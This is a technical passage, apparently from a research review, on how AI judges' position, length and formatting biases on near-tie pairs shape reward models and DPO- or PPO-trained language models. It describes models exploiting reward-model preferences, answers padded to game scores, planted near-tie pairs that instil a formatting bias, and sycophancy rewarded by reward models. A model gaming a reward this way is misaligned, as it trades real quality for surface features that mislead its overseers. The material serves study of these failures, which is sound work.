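Majority votes did no better than the best single judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 49.4, compared with 48.9 for a majority vote of the top five judges and 45.7 for a vote of all twelve. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising wins for the first answer, wins for the second and ties. The result fits Ferrara and colleagues' point that a panel can't remove a bias its members share. However, some of the judges' apparent errors may be the annotator's, since five judges that all disagree with one person could be right.

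### Indecision as position bias

Like length and style, answer order can settle a close pair: the judge may pick whichever answer comes first. GPT-4o-mini voted 50 times on each of Yagubyan's 29 evenly matched pairs, and in 21 of them it gave most of its votes to the answer shown first. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17, which could be chance.

Another paper titled *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias with 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4's repeated verdicts matched its most common verdict 97% of the time, but it preferred the same answer in both orders only 82% of the time, so randomness alone can't explain why its verdicts changed with the order. For Claude 3 Haiku, the two figures were 89% and 57%.

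The researchers report that judges became more consistent as the quality gap grew. Their measure of the gap partly guarantees this result. For each competing model and task, let $w$ and $l$ be the shares of comparisons that the model won and lost in both orders, and let $f$ be the share in which the winner changed with the order. The researchers counted changed verdicts and ties as half a win and defined the gap as the distance of the win rate from one half, which works out as

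$$\text{gap} = \frac{|w-l|}{2} \le \frac{1-f}{2}.$$

If 40% of the verdicts change with the order, the gap can't exceed 0.3, whatever the answers are like. The formula still allows an evenly matched model to win half its comparisons and lose half with perfect consistency, so the low consistency near a gap of zero is evidence about the judges. But the gap is an average over a whole task, so a gap of zero can include many clear wins and losses.

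A small check in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) avoids the circularity. A model compared pairs of research papers in both orders on 20 possible criticisms. Its consistency rose with the gap in the papers' review scores, but only weakly. The researchers had deliberately chosen papers that were far apart in quality, which may have left too few close pairs to show a stronger effect.

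Position bias varies widely between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. A judge that chose at random would be inconsistent about half the time, so Llama's figure implies a preference for one position.

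### What swapping the order leaves for length to decide

A simple extension of the earlier judge model shows what happens to these position-driven verdicts. Add a bonus $c$ for the answer shown first:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta z \pm c),$$

with a plus sign when A comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. Now take a noise-free judge, which always picks the answer with the higher total. If one answer's lead in $aq + bz$ is larger than $c$, that answer wins in both orders. If the lead is smaller than $c$, the first-shown answer wins both times, which means that each answer wins once.

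If the judge's choice changes when the two answers are swapped, a pipeline that runs the judge in both orders will treat the result as a tie. A pipeline that runs it once, in random order, will store a random label. In either case, the label has no consistent connection to length or style. Position bias becomes systematic only if the order depends on some feature of the answers, for example if a script always shows the newer model's answer first.

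However, the surface feature counts towards the lead that has to exceed $c$. Suppose the two answers are equally good, $b = c = 0.5$, and length differences have a standard deviation of one unit. In 32% of these pairs, one answer is more than a unit longer and wins in both orders. If the pipeline drops the inconsistent pairs, the longer answer wins every remaining label. If it asks the judge only once per pair, in random order, the longer answer wins 66% of the labels. The expected push towards length in the first update is the same in both cases, because the labels decided by order cancel out on average and the 32% decided by length are kept either way.

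Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, observed the position-driven half of this pattern. They had a judge vote four times on each pair, using two wordings of the prompt in both orders. With temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, Qwen3.6-27B split its votes two against two 929 times. In 905 of these ties, it had voted for the first-shown answer all four times, whichever answer that was. In a separate test at the normal temperature, adding a clause that favoured the second position shifted the ties that way.

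Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 also raised Qwen's share of split votes from 19% to 39%. The increase averaged 36.8 points on items where Qwen had shown little leaning at temperature 1, and 0.7 points where it had clearly leaned towards the right answer. Since every item had a right answer, that leaning measures the judge's own uncertainty. Feng and colleagues noticed the 905 ties only after the experiment. For another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the share of split votes rose only from 6.9% to 7.8%.

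How split votes are handled can change how good a judge appears. Deciding them with a fair coin flip instead of leaving them undecided shifted the measured effect of the lower temperature on Qwen's accuracy by 9.8 points, because a coin flip is right half the time. On a true near-tie there is no right answer, so storing the result of the flip only adds noise.

Stronger judges decide fewer pairs by position. Across the criteria in *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen2.5-7B picked the same position in both orders in 49% of decisions, compared with 7% for GPT-5 and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unless the stronger judges call more ties, they have to decide more of the close pairs on content or style. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, but the strongest preference for Markdown among the five that Soumik tested. One model isn't enough to establish a pattern,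 but it shows that low position bias doesn't guarantee that a judge's other biases are small.

### Separating flips from preferences

Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays exactly the same. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, call this flipping noise and remove it before measuring position and length bias. They treat each verdict as an underlying decision that the judge reverses with probability $q$. If $p$ is the observed rate at which the judge agrees with people, the rate without flips is

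$$\frac{p-q}{1-2q}.$$

They define position bias as the difference in this corrected rate between showing the human-preferred answer first and showing it second. If the observed rates are 74% and 58% and $q$ is 0.1, the corrected rates are 80% and 60%. The bias is then 20 points, compared with 16 points using the observed rates.

This reverses the earlier label-noise formula. Repeated voting also removes flips, but not the judge's preference for length. Yagubyan estimated that a majority of 11 votes would match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time on average. On a near-tie, the extra votes make the label a more reliable record of whatever the judge prefers.

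The correction is hard to apply to near-ties because it needs a human-preferred answer, which a near-tie doesn't have. A researcher would instead have to measure how often the judge picks the longer or the first-shown answer. Flip rates also differ between pairs, so a single average $q$ would overcorrect pairs with stable verdicts and undercorrect pairs with unstable ones. In Yagubyan's data, each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight of the 29 pairs, and on another eight it went against its own majority verdict more than 20% of the time.

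### Pairs that are hard but not close

A judge can also be undecided when one answer is clearly better by the intended standard. *JudgeBench* (2024) consists of such pairs, drawn from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding problems. One answer in each pair is correct, but the judge may have to solve the problem to know which. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on them.

Stronger judges do much better on *JudgeBench* pairs. In Norman and colleagues' tests in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, against 66.7% for GPT-4o. When sixteen judges saw the pairs in both orders, the median judge changed its verdict on 17% of *JudgeBench* pairs, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed theirs less often on *JudgeBench* than on MT-Bench, presumably because they could work out the answers. How often a judge changes its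 verdict evidently depends on what it can detect as well as on the true quality gap.

When a judge can't tell which answer in a *JudgeBench* pair is right, it treats the pair like a tie, and length or confident wording may decide the label. That label can be wrong, so it does more harm than a biased label on a true near-tie. It is also easier to prevent, because a more capable judge will pick the right answer, whereas greater capability doesn't help a judge choose between two equally good answers.

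Judges have improved much more on one kind of comparison than on the other. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, accuracy on *JudgeBench* rose from 66.7% to 75.1% to 81.2%. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, again excluding pairs that people called ties, barely changed, at 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6%.

### The missing plot

None of these studies plots the influence of a surface feature against an independently measured quality gap. Shi and colleagues varied the gap but measured it using the judges' own verdicts, and the review-score check covered only position. *PRIMEAPE* comes closest because it includes a surface feature and pairs that humans rated as ties, but it only allows a comparison between those ties and the full set of pairs.

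The earlier judge model gives length a fixed weight, and it already predicts that the share of labels contradicting quality rises from about 8% to 28% as typical quality gaps shrink. A rising share in such a plot would therefore confirm that near-ties are where the bias decides the most labels, but it would not show that the judge gives length more weight on those pairs. Testing that would require comparing how much a given length difference changes the log-odds of winning at each level of quality gap. HelpSteer2's seven-level human grades would be a good place to start.

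## How much do biased labels on close pairs change the trained model?

A few hundred labels on close pairs can give a reward model a strong preference for bold text or lists if the labels all favor that formatting and little else in the data bears on it. A language model trained on that reward then uses the formatting more often. The size of the increase depends on how often the model used the formatting before training and whether it keeps writing new answers during training. Experiments with ordinary preference labels show changes in the same direction, but not how much of the change comes from close pairs.

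### Pairs that differ only in formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest controlled test in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scores several models' answers to each prompt, and kept 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.0. They then deleted the pairs that contained the format under study, either bold text or lists. They added a small number of artificial near-ties to this baseline. To make each one, they paired an answer that contained the format with a copy that had the formatting removed, and labelled the formatted version as better.

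They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture, then tested it on 200 pairs of the same kind for each format. The table shows how often the reward model gave the formatted version the higher score. Each figure below the first row comes from a separate reward model, trained with only that format added.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Scored bold higher | Scored lists higher |
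|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A reward model trained with both additions (0.70% bold and 1.40% lists) scored bold higher in 83% of pairs and lists higher in 80%. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the two smaller amounts of bold may have had little effect, though even the smallest amount of lists clearly had an effect.

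For a dataset of 71,600 pairs, 0.70% is about 500 pairs, or fewer if the deletions shrank the baseline. The effect of so few pairs is less surprising given that the baseline had no pairs with bold text. The added pairs were the reward model's only direct evidence about bold text, and all of them favored it. When a feature wins every comparison, a larger bonus for it always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so there is no finite best value and the bonus keeps growing until training stops. In an ordinary dataset, many other pairs would also have bold text on the winning or losing side, so these 500 labels would be only part of the evidence.

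The percentages also measure how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much. If nothing but formatting affected the score, the formatted version would win every pair with a bonus of either 0.1 or 3. When the answers also differ in quality, only the larger bonus would often put a worse answer ahead of a better one.

### From the reward model to the language model

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to select a language model's answers or train on them. In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one, without any further training. With the reward model that had both additions, as the number of candidates grew, the share of Llama 3 8B's selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

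For offline DPO, Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Formatting became more common with all four reward models, including the baseline, so deleting every formatted pair from the reward model's data didn't prevent the increase.

The comparison of offline and online training used a different model, a version of Llama 3 8B that almost never used bold text. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO split them into three rounds, and in each round the newest model generated the answers. The third method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF that generates new answers throughout training. The length-controlled win rate in the table adjusts the judge's verdicts for answer length.

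| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger changes in the last two rows to exploration, because an online method keeps sampling new answers and can find what the reward model favours. A rough calculation for bold text illustrates this. If the starting model's five answers to a prompt were independent, fewer than 2% of prompts would produce an answer with bold text, so offline DPO would have few such answers to select. After one round of iterative DPO, the model was about as biased as after the full offline run. If 4.2% of its answers contained bold text, about 19% of prompts in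 the second round would produce at least one answer with bold text.

The methods differed in more than their use of fresh samples. Iterative DPO replaced the reference model after each round, which let the trained model drift further from where it began. PPO also started with a weaker drift penalty than DPO (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.1).

### How much of the change came from the added pairs?

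The final rates don't include an online run with the baseline reward model, so the effect of the added pairs is hard to isolate. An earlier model had the same starting point and training settings as Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO run, but its reward model was trained on a larger collection of existing preference data. The earlier model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, compared with 26.9% in Zhang and colleagues' run. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce at least as much formatting as data with a planted bias.

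The extra formatting also came with signs of better quality. Iterative DPO more than tripled the length-controlled win rate and raised the mathematics score by 3.6 points, while PPO lowered the mathematics score by 3.3. Models that learned to exploit a keyword, by contrast, collapsed. However, the win rate is a weak measure of quality here because GPT-4 is the judge, and length control doesn't remove its preference for formatting. Some of the gain may come from that preference.

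No reward model was trained on the same added pairs with random labels. With 500 random labels, the share favoring either side is typically only about 2 percentage points from 50%, so such a model would probably have stayed close to the baseline. If a run with the labels reversed had produced an equally strong preference for plain text, it would have confirmed that the direction of the labels was responsible, and not just exposure to unusual pairs.

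### One-sided labels and real ones

Every added label favoured the format, and a real judge's labels can be nearly as one-sided. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs that differed only in bold text, it chose the bold version 80% of the time, called a tie 19% and chose the plain version 1%. If a pipeline dropped the ties, 99% of the remaining labels would favour bold. For lists, the figure would be about 95%.

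The pairs are less realistic than the labels. Two answers sampled from a model usually differ in length, wording and content as well as formatting, and any of these can influence the judge. The formatted answer then wins less consistently, and the reward model can fit the labels using other features.

The effect also depends on how a pipeline collects labels. UltraFeedback averages GPT-4's ratings on four aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Zephyr was trained on these labels with DPO, and its implicit reward favoured the bold version in only 37.5% of Zhang and colleagues' test pairs. GPT-4's strong preference for bold text in direct comparisons evidently didn't carry over to Zephyr.

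Labels can change a model a great deal even when annotators disagree. In the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues with signed answers, when two answers differed only in the name, the one with a name typical of Black Americans won about 67% of the simulated annotators' votes. DPO still made these names nearly universal in both Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller model. Names are an especially easy feature to change because the starting model used both kinds about equally and switching between them doesn't lower quality.

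Real annotators' labels had a milder effect on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Its answers grew from 310 to 378 tokens, but its Markdown rate hardly moved, from 56.0% to 56.7%. The preference for formatting had still entered the model's implicit reward, which shows that a bias can be present there without visibly affecting the outputs. On new pairs, the implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices 6.7 percentage points more accurately when the two answers differed in formatting than when they didn't.

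*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. When only one answer in a training pair had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The paper then tested reward models and AI judges on answers rewritten to differ mainly in structure, and the models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. The higher rate is weak evidence of amplification, because people liked the lists nearly as much when little else differed, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs.

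Jargon is a better example of amplification. Only 54.4% of the labels favoured it, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. This comparison is observational, so the reward models may have learned the preference from another feature that accompanies jargon in the training data.

### Evidence from other judges and reward models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labelled the same answers in two ways, with GPT-4o as the judge and with a rule that preferred the answer from the larger model, and changed nothing else. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average than the other model. The researchers think GPT-4o's length bias is the likely cause, but GPT-4o may also have picked answers with more useful content. The comparison also doesn't separate close pairs from clear ones.

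*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) similarly compared an ordinary reward model with a corrected one. After DPO on the ordinary model's labels, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 wrote longer answers with more bold text and paragraph breaks. After DPO on the corrected model's labels, these features increased little or not at all; in one example, Gemma 2's answer went from five paragraphs to six. This is further evidence that the labels cause the change in style, although it rests on a few sample answers.

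### When a small tilt grows

To predict whether training will make a feature more common, Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that the answer with the feature wins:

$$B = E\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

Here $y_1$ is an answer with the feature and $y_0$ is one without it, both drawn from the starting model's answers to the same prompt. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge and the reward model fits the judge's preferences perfectly, each log-odds equals the difference between the two answers' rewards. $B$ is then the gap in average reward between answers with the feature and answers without it.

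Each close pair adds little to $B$, but together they can determine its sign. Suppose that in the clear mixed pairs, headings appear on the better answer as often as on the worse one, with similar margins in both cases. The log-odds from those pairs then cancel, so any tilt in the close pairs determines the sign of $B$.

A small $B$ can change the trained model a lot when the drift penalty is weak. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose half the starting model's answers have headings, all the answers are equally good, and the judge picks the one with headings 55% of the time. Then $B = \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model uses headings in 55% of its answers, the same as the judge's rate. With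 $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of headings grow by a factor of $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$, and the share rises to 88%.

The starting model must also use the feature in some answers and not in others. Under weak optimisation, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that already have the feature. This is about 0.20 for lists in Zhang and colleagues' starting model but only 0.004 for bold text, which fits the much larger increase in lists under offline DPO. In later rounds of iterative DPO, bold text was common enough for selection to affect it.

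A small tilt may disappear if the reward model fits the judge imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the win probabilities of mixed pairs, and suppose that all those probabilities, actual and fitted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Shapira and colleagues proved that the reward gap is at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the subtracted term is $0.02/0.09 \approx 0.22$. A uniform tilt must then exceed about 55.5% to guarantee a positive gap, so the 55% tilt above is slightly too small. In an artificial example with four answers and inconsistent preferences among them, $B$ is $+0.32$ but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of $-0.07$.

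Their experiments support the prediction about direction, but only for sycophancy and for reward models trained on human comparisons. A 0.4-billion-parameter reward model gave answers that endorsed the user's mistake the higher average score about as often as a 7-billion-parameter one did. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two kinds of answer, so some of the score gap may reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement.

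### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

A feature can win most comparisons and still have a negative $B$. In the earlier example, headings had a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten comparisons and a 1% chance in the tenth, where they accompanied a serious mistake. They won 54% of the time overall, but $B$ is about $-0.09$, because one comparison at 1% lowers $B$ by as much as about eleven comparisons at 60% raise it.

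Suppose that in such a case the starting model writes 50% plain answers, 45% sound answers with headings and 5% mistaken answers with headings. If plain answers get a reward of 0, sound answers with headings get $+0.41$, the log-odds of a 60% win rate, and mistaken ones get $-4.60$. The table shows the ideal trained model at four strengths of the drift penalty.

| $\beta$ | Answers with headings | Mistaken answers |
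|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.98% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 50.01% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 98.1% | about 0% |

With a very strong penalty, headings become slightly less common, as the negative $B$ predicts. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, they become almost universal, because the model has learned to avoid the mistake while keeping the headings, and the heavy losses no longer reduce their use. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which a feature becomes more common under weak optimisation but less common under strong optimisation because a few answers without it have very high rewards.

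The result also assumes that the reward model can detect the mistake. If it could detect only the headings, it would fit their overall win rate of 54% and give every answer with headings a bonus of $\ln(0.541/0.459) \approx 0.16$. The trained model would then use headings more often at every penalty strength, and it would also make the mistake more often.

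## Does length growth in repeated AI-labelled training come from close pairs?

When developers train a model over several rounds on AI labels, its answers often get longer each round. Close pairs could explain this. A model's answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so a labeller biased toward length could pick the longer answer in many pairs, and the next round would begin with longer answers. Close pairs may contribute to the growth, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the main cause. Answers also lengthen after a single round of training on human labels, and some repeated runs used a scoring rule that favours longer answers on every pair.

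### How much longer the answers became

Yuan and colleagues reported in 2024 that their self-rewarding model's answers grew longer over rounds of training. They listed this among the study's limitations because longer answers tend to get higher estimates of quality.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give a fuller record of length growth in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They began with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose answers averaged 901 characters. One ordinary round of DPO, on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, raised the average to 1,409. They then ran four more rounds, in each of which the current model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 new prompts, a scorer picked the better one, and the model was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The average reached 1,709 characters when the scorer was PairRM, a small reward model that ranks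 answers, and 2,412 when it was the model's own implicit reward.

The first round of DPO added 508 characters, compared with 300 for the four PairRM rounds combined. The first round used other models' answers, which are usually less alike than two answers from one model.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline closer to Yuan and colleagues' method. The model again rated its own answers, but wrote 16 per prompt instead of four. The table gives its win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length adjustment.

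| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, raw | 15.5% | 21.3% | 22.4% | 19.8% |
| Zephyr 7B, length-controlled | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, raw | 10.7% | 17.8% | 17.9% | 17.2% |

Llama's raw and length-controlled win rates both fell in the third round. Padding may have contributed, but padding alone should have lowered only the length-controlled rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall. They also searched for the length penalty that would make the chosen and rejected answers equally long on average, and for this judge's labels the best penalty was zero. So at least one AI judge, comparing answers from a single model, didn't favour the longer ones overall.

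### The argument from similar answers

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the most direct case that similar answers contribute to length growth. They trained another 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 60,000 pairs, changing the labels, the answers and the prompts one after another.

| Prompts | Answers | Labels | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
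| UltraFeedback | Other models' | GPT-4 | 1,664 | 20.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Other models' | PairRM | 1,623 | 20.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Its own | PairRM | 2,198 | 23.7% |
| Model-written | Its own | PairRM | 2,130 | 26.0% |

Replacing GPT-4 with PairRM made hardly any difference. Switching to the model's own answers added 575 characters, or 35%. Shen and colleagues then spread a fixed number of pairs over more rounds, which improved performance further but made the answers longer.

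To find out why, they measured how similar the two answers in each pair were, using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and then comparing the lists. Pairs of the model's own answers had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the UltraFeedback pairs. The starting model also assigned similar log probabilities to its own two answers, averaging −107.8 for the chosen answer and −110.4 for the rejected one. For the UltraFeedback pairs, the averages were −361.5 and −461.1.

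From this they hypothesised that a reward model has trouble ranking such similar answers, but that the DPO loss still forces the model being trained to separate them. They think this exaggerates the gradient and leads to long, less informative answers. They blame the loss more than the labeller.

Both steps are open to objection. An unreliable ranking favours long answers only if the labeller is also biased towards length, because random mistakes mostly cancel. Similar wording is an imperfect sign of a small quality gap, because two solutions to an arithmetic problem can be identical except for the final number.

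DPO's gradient weights every pair equally at the start of training, so how strongly a pair pushes the model towards longer answers depends on how much its two answers differ in length. Similar answers probably differ less in length than unrelated ones, so more similar pairs should produce a weaker push.

Training on its own answers might change a model more for a simpler reason. The model is likely to write those answers again, so the same modest preference for length acts directly on its normal output. Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiments are consistent with this, as they found much larger changes when the model kept writing new answers. For this explanation to hold, the answers must come from the model being trained, but they needn't be close in quality.

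### What the AIPO loss changes

Shen and colleagues' remedy changes the DPO loss and keeps all the pairs. Let $s_\theta$ be the log of how many times more likely the chosen answer is than the rejected one under the model in training, and let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity under the reference model. The new loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary DPO. With a positive $\alpha$, a pair gets more weight if the reference model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The full method, called AIPO, adds a term that keeps the chosen answers likely.

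In repeated rounds, the new loss performed about as well as the alternatives while producing much shorter answers. The shorter answers may not confirm the diagnosis, because the loss also works partly as a length penalty. A longer answer usually has a lower total probability, since each extra word multiplies the total by another number below one. In Shen and colleagues' data, the correlation between length and log probability was −0.69.

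Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and each token lowers the log probability by 0.27, about the average for the model's own answers. A pair then starts with a weight of 0.47 if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.53 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles a length penalty, but note that $s_{\text{ref}}$ follows the length difference only loosely (a correlation of −0.47).

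SPPO is a rival method that uses the same prompts and labeller as AIPO. AIPO's final model gave shorter answers than SPPO's with Llama 3 8B, averaging 1,977 characters against 2,066, but longer ones with Mistral 7B, averaging 2,423 against 2,163.

### Growth from one round of human labels

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found strong length growth without an AI judge or repeated rounds. The paper used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets with human labels. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the HH dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they got longer as the drift penalty got weaker.

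It seems odd that a 5% difference in the data could double the length of the output. One explanation is that the DPO loss lengthens answers by itself. But the formula for the end point of DPO, from Moya and colleagues, shows that a small preference may be enough. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, scores stay small, and the starting model's answers vary in length as much as those in the data. The average squared difference $V_z$ is then twice the variance of length, and the learned weight on length is

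$$w_z = \frac{2\,m_z}{\beta V_z} = \frac{m_z}{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\,z},$$

where $m_z$ is the average lead in length of the chosen answer. If lengths follow a normal distribution, multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{w_z z}$ raises the average length by $w_z\,\mathrm{Var}\,z$, which comes to

$$\frac{m_z}{\beta}.$$

For the HH dialogues, $m_z$ is 3.9 tokens. Answers should therefore grow by 39 tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, or half their length, and by 78 tokens with $\beta = 0.05$, which doubles them. The assumptions are crude, but the result has the right size and the right dependence on $\beta$. In repeated training, where the reference model is usually updated after each round, the same 3.9-token lead could add this much length every round.

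An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the preference more cleanly, although it concerns bold headings, not length. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold sections per answer. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three sections beat one with two, it wrote 81.1. With the labels reversed, it wrote 1.1. When both answers had three sections, it wrote 6.1, almost the same as before training. So DPO greatly exaggerated a small, consistent difference but didn't inflate a feature on which the two answers were equal.

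Park and colleagues' own remedy builds on this. They add a term to the DPO loss,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. When the chosen answer is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of its win, so the model has less reason to learn a preference for length. On the HH dialogues, the model trained this way ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers almost half as long. The correction treats every pair alike and makes no use of how close the answers are in quality.

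### Scores that add up over words

Park and colleagues also examined how the implicit reward varied with length. It had little or no relation to length on answers in the training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the trained model wrote. They conclude that the model extrapolates badly outside its training data.

Part of this pattern would appear even in a model with no preference for length. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, where each token contributes the log of the factor by which training changed its probability. When the trained model generates the answer, its tokens tend to be ones that training made more likely, so the average contribution is positive. Longer answers have more tokens, so their totals tend to be higher.

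This matters for methods that use the implicit reward as the labeller. In the first round of one such method, proposed by Chen and colleagues, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. After they subtracted a penalty of 0.023 per character from each score, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter. The trained Zephyr model's answers averaged 2,570 characters without the penalty and 2,109 with it. The same arithmetic may explain why the answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment grew by about 1,000 characters with implicit-reward labels but by only 300 with PairRM.

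In these runs, a scorer that sums over tokens gives longer answers an advantage whether the quality gap is large or small. The advantage would decide more of the close pairs, because little else separates the answers, but removing those pairs wouldn't eliminate the advantage.

### Labels from GPT-4o and labels from model size

The relabelling comparison in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* is better evidence about an actual AI judge. GPT-4o's labels led to answers about 200 characters longer than those from labels set by model size. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of the pairs, so the whole difference in length came from the other 19.5%.

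Those disagreements probably include many near-ties. If two answers are equally good, GPT-4o's choice should match the size rule only about half the time. If every disagreement came from a near-tie, near-ties would make up 39% of the dataset. That is an upper estimate, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer and GPT-4o can make mistakes on clear pairs.

The 200 characters may overstate GPT-4o's preference for longer answers, though. Under the size rule, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. The researchers think the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. The size rule therefore trained the model towards shorter answers, and even a judge with no length preference might have produced a model that wrote longer answers than the one trained with the size rule.

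GPT-4o may also favour length on clear pairs, as the judges in *PRIMEAPE* did. If so, a model could learn this preference for length without any close pairs.

### Longer because better

Some of the extra length may be worth having. When Shen and colleagues switched to the model's own answers, the length-controlled win rate rose by 2.9 points along with the length. Chen and colleagues' penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%, but doubling it cut the answers to 876 characters and brought the win rate back down to 14.4%. The raw win rate fell too, from 19.3% to 9.1%.

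The training runs with human labels still suggest that much of the growth was padding. Ordinary DPO on the HH dialogues almost doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and drift kept increasing. The length-regularised model improved more slowly but eventually reached a higher win rate than ordinary DPO. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns length first because it is easy to learn, and then fails to learn the subtler features of a good answer.

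### Narrowing of the features that win

Kim and colleagues see length growth as part of a wider narrowing in the features that models' answers emphasise. They describe each preference by features such as conciseness, formality or depth, and argue that repeated training rewards the most popular feature until it displaces the others. GPT-4o inferred which features each trained model's answers emphasised, and the mix drifted away from the initial model's over the four rounds. The models also agreed less with human labels on harmlessness and honesty.

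The method tries to keep the mix of features steady. A classifier predicts which features suit a new prompt, an adjustment makes the overall mix match the original human data, and GPT-4o turns the features into written instructions for the model. After four rounds, answers averaged 1,187 characters, up only slightly from 1,135. Adding length penalties to the PairRM run was less effective. The better of the two tested lowered its average only from 1,709 to 1,613.

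However, the ablation tests cast doubt on narrowing as the cause of the length growth. When Kim and colleagues assigned features at random, ignoring both the prompt and the human mix, the answers still averaged only 1,211 characters. The written instructions therefore seem to keep answers short even when they don't preserve the original mix, perhaps by giving the model something other than length to vary.

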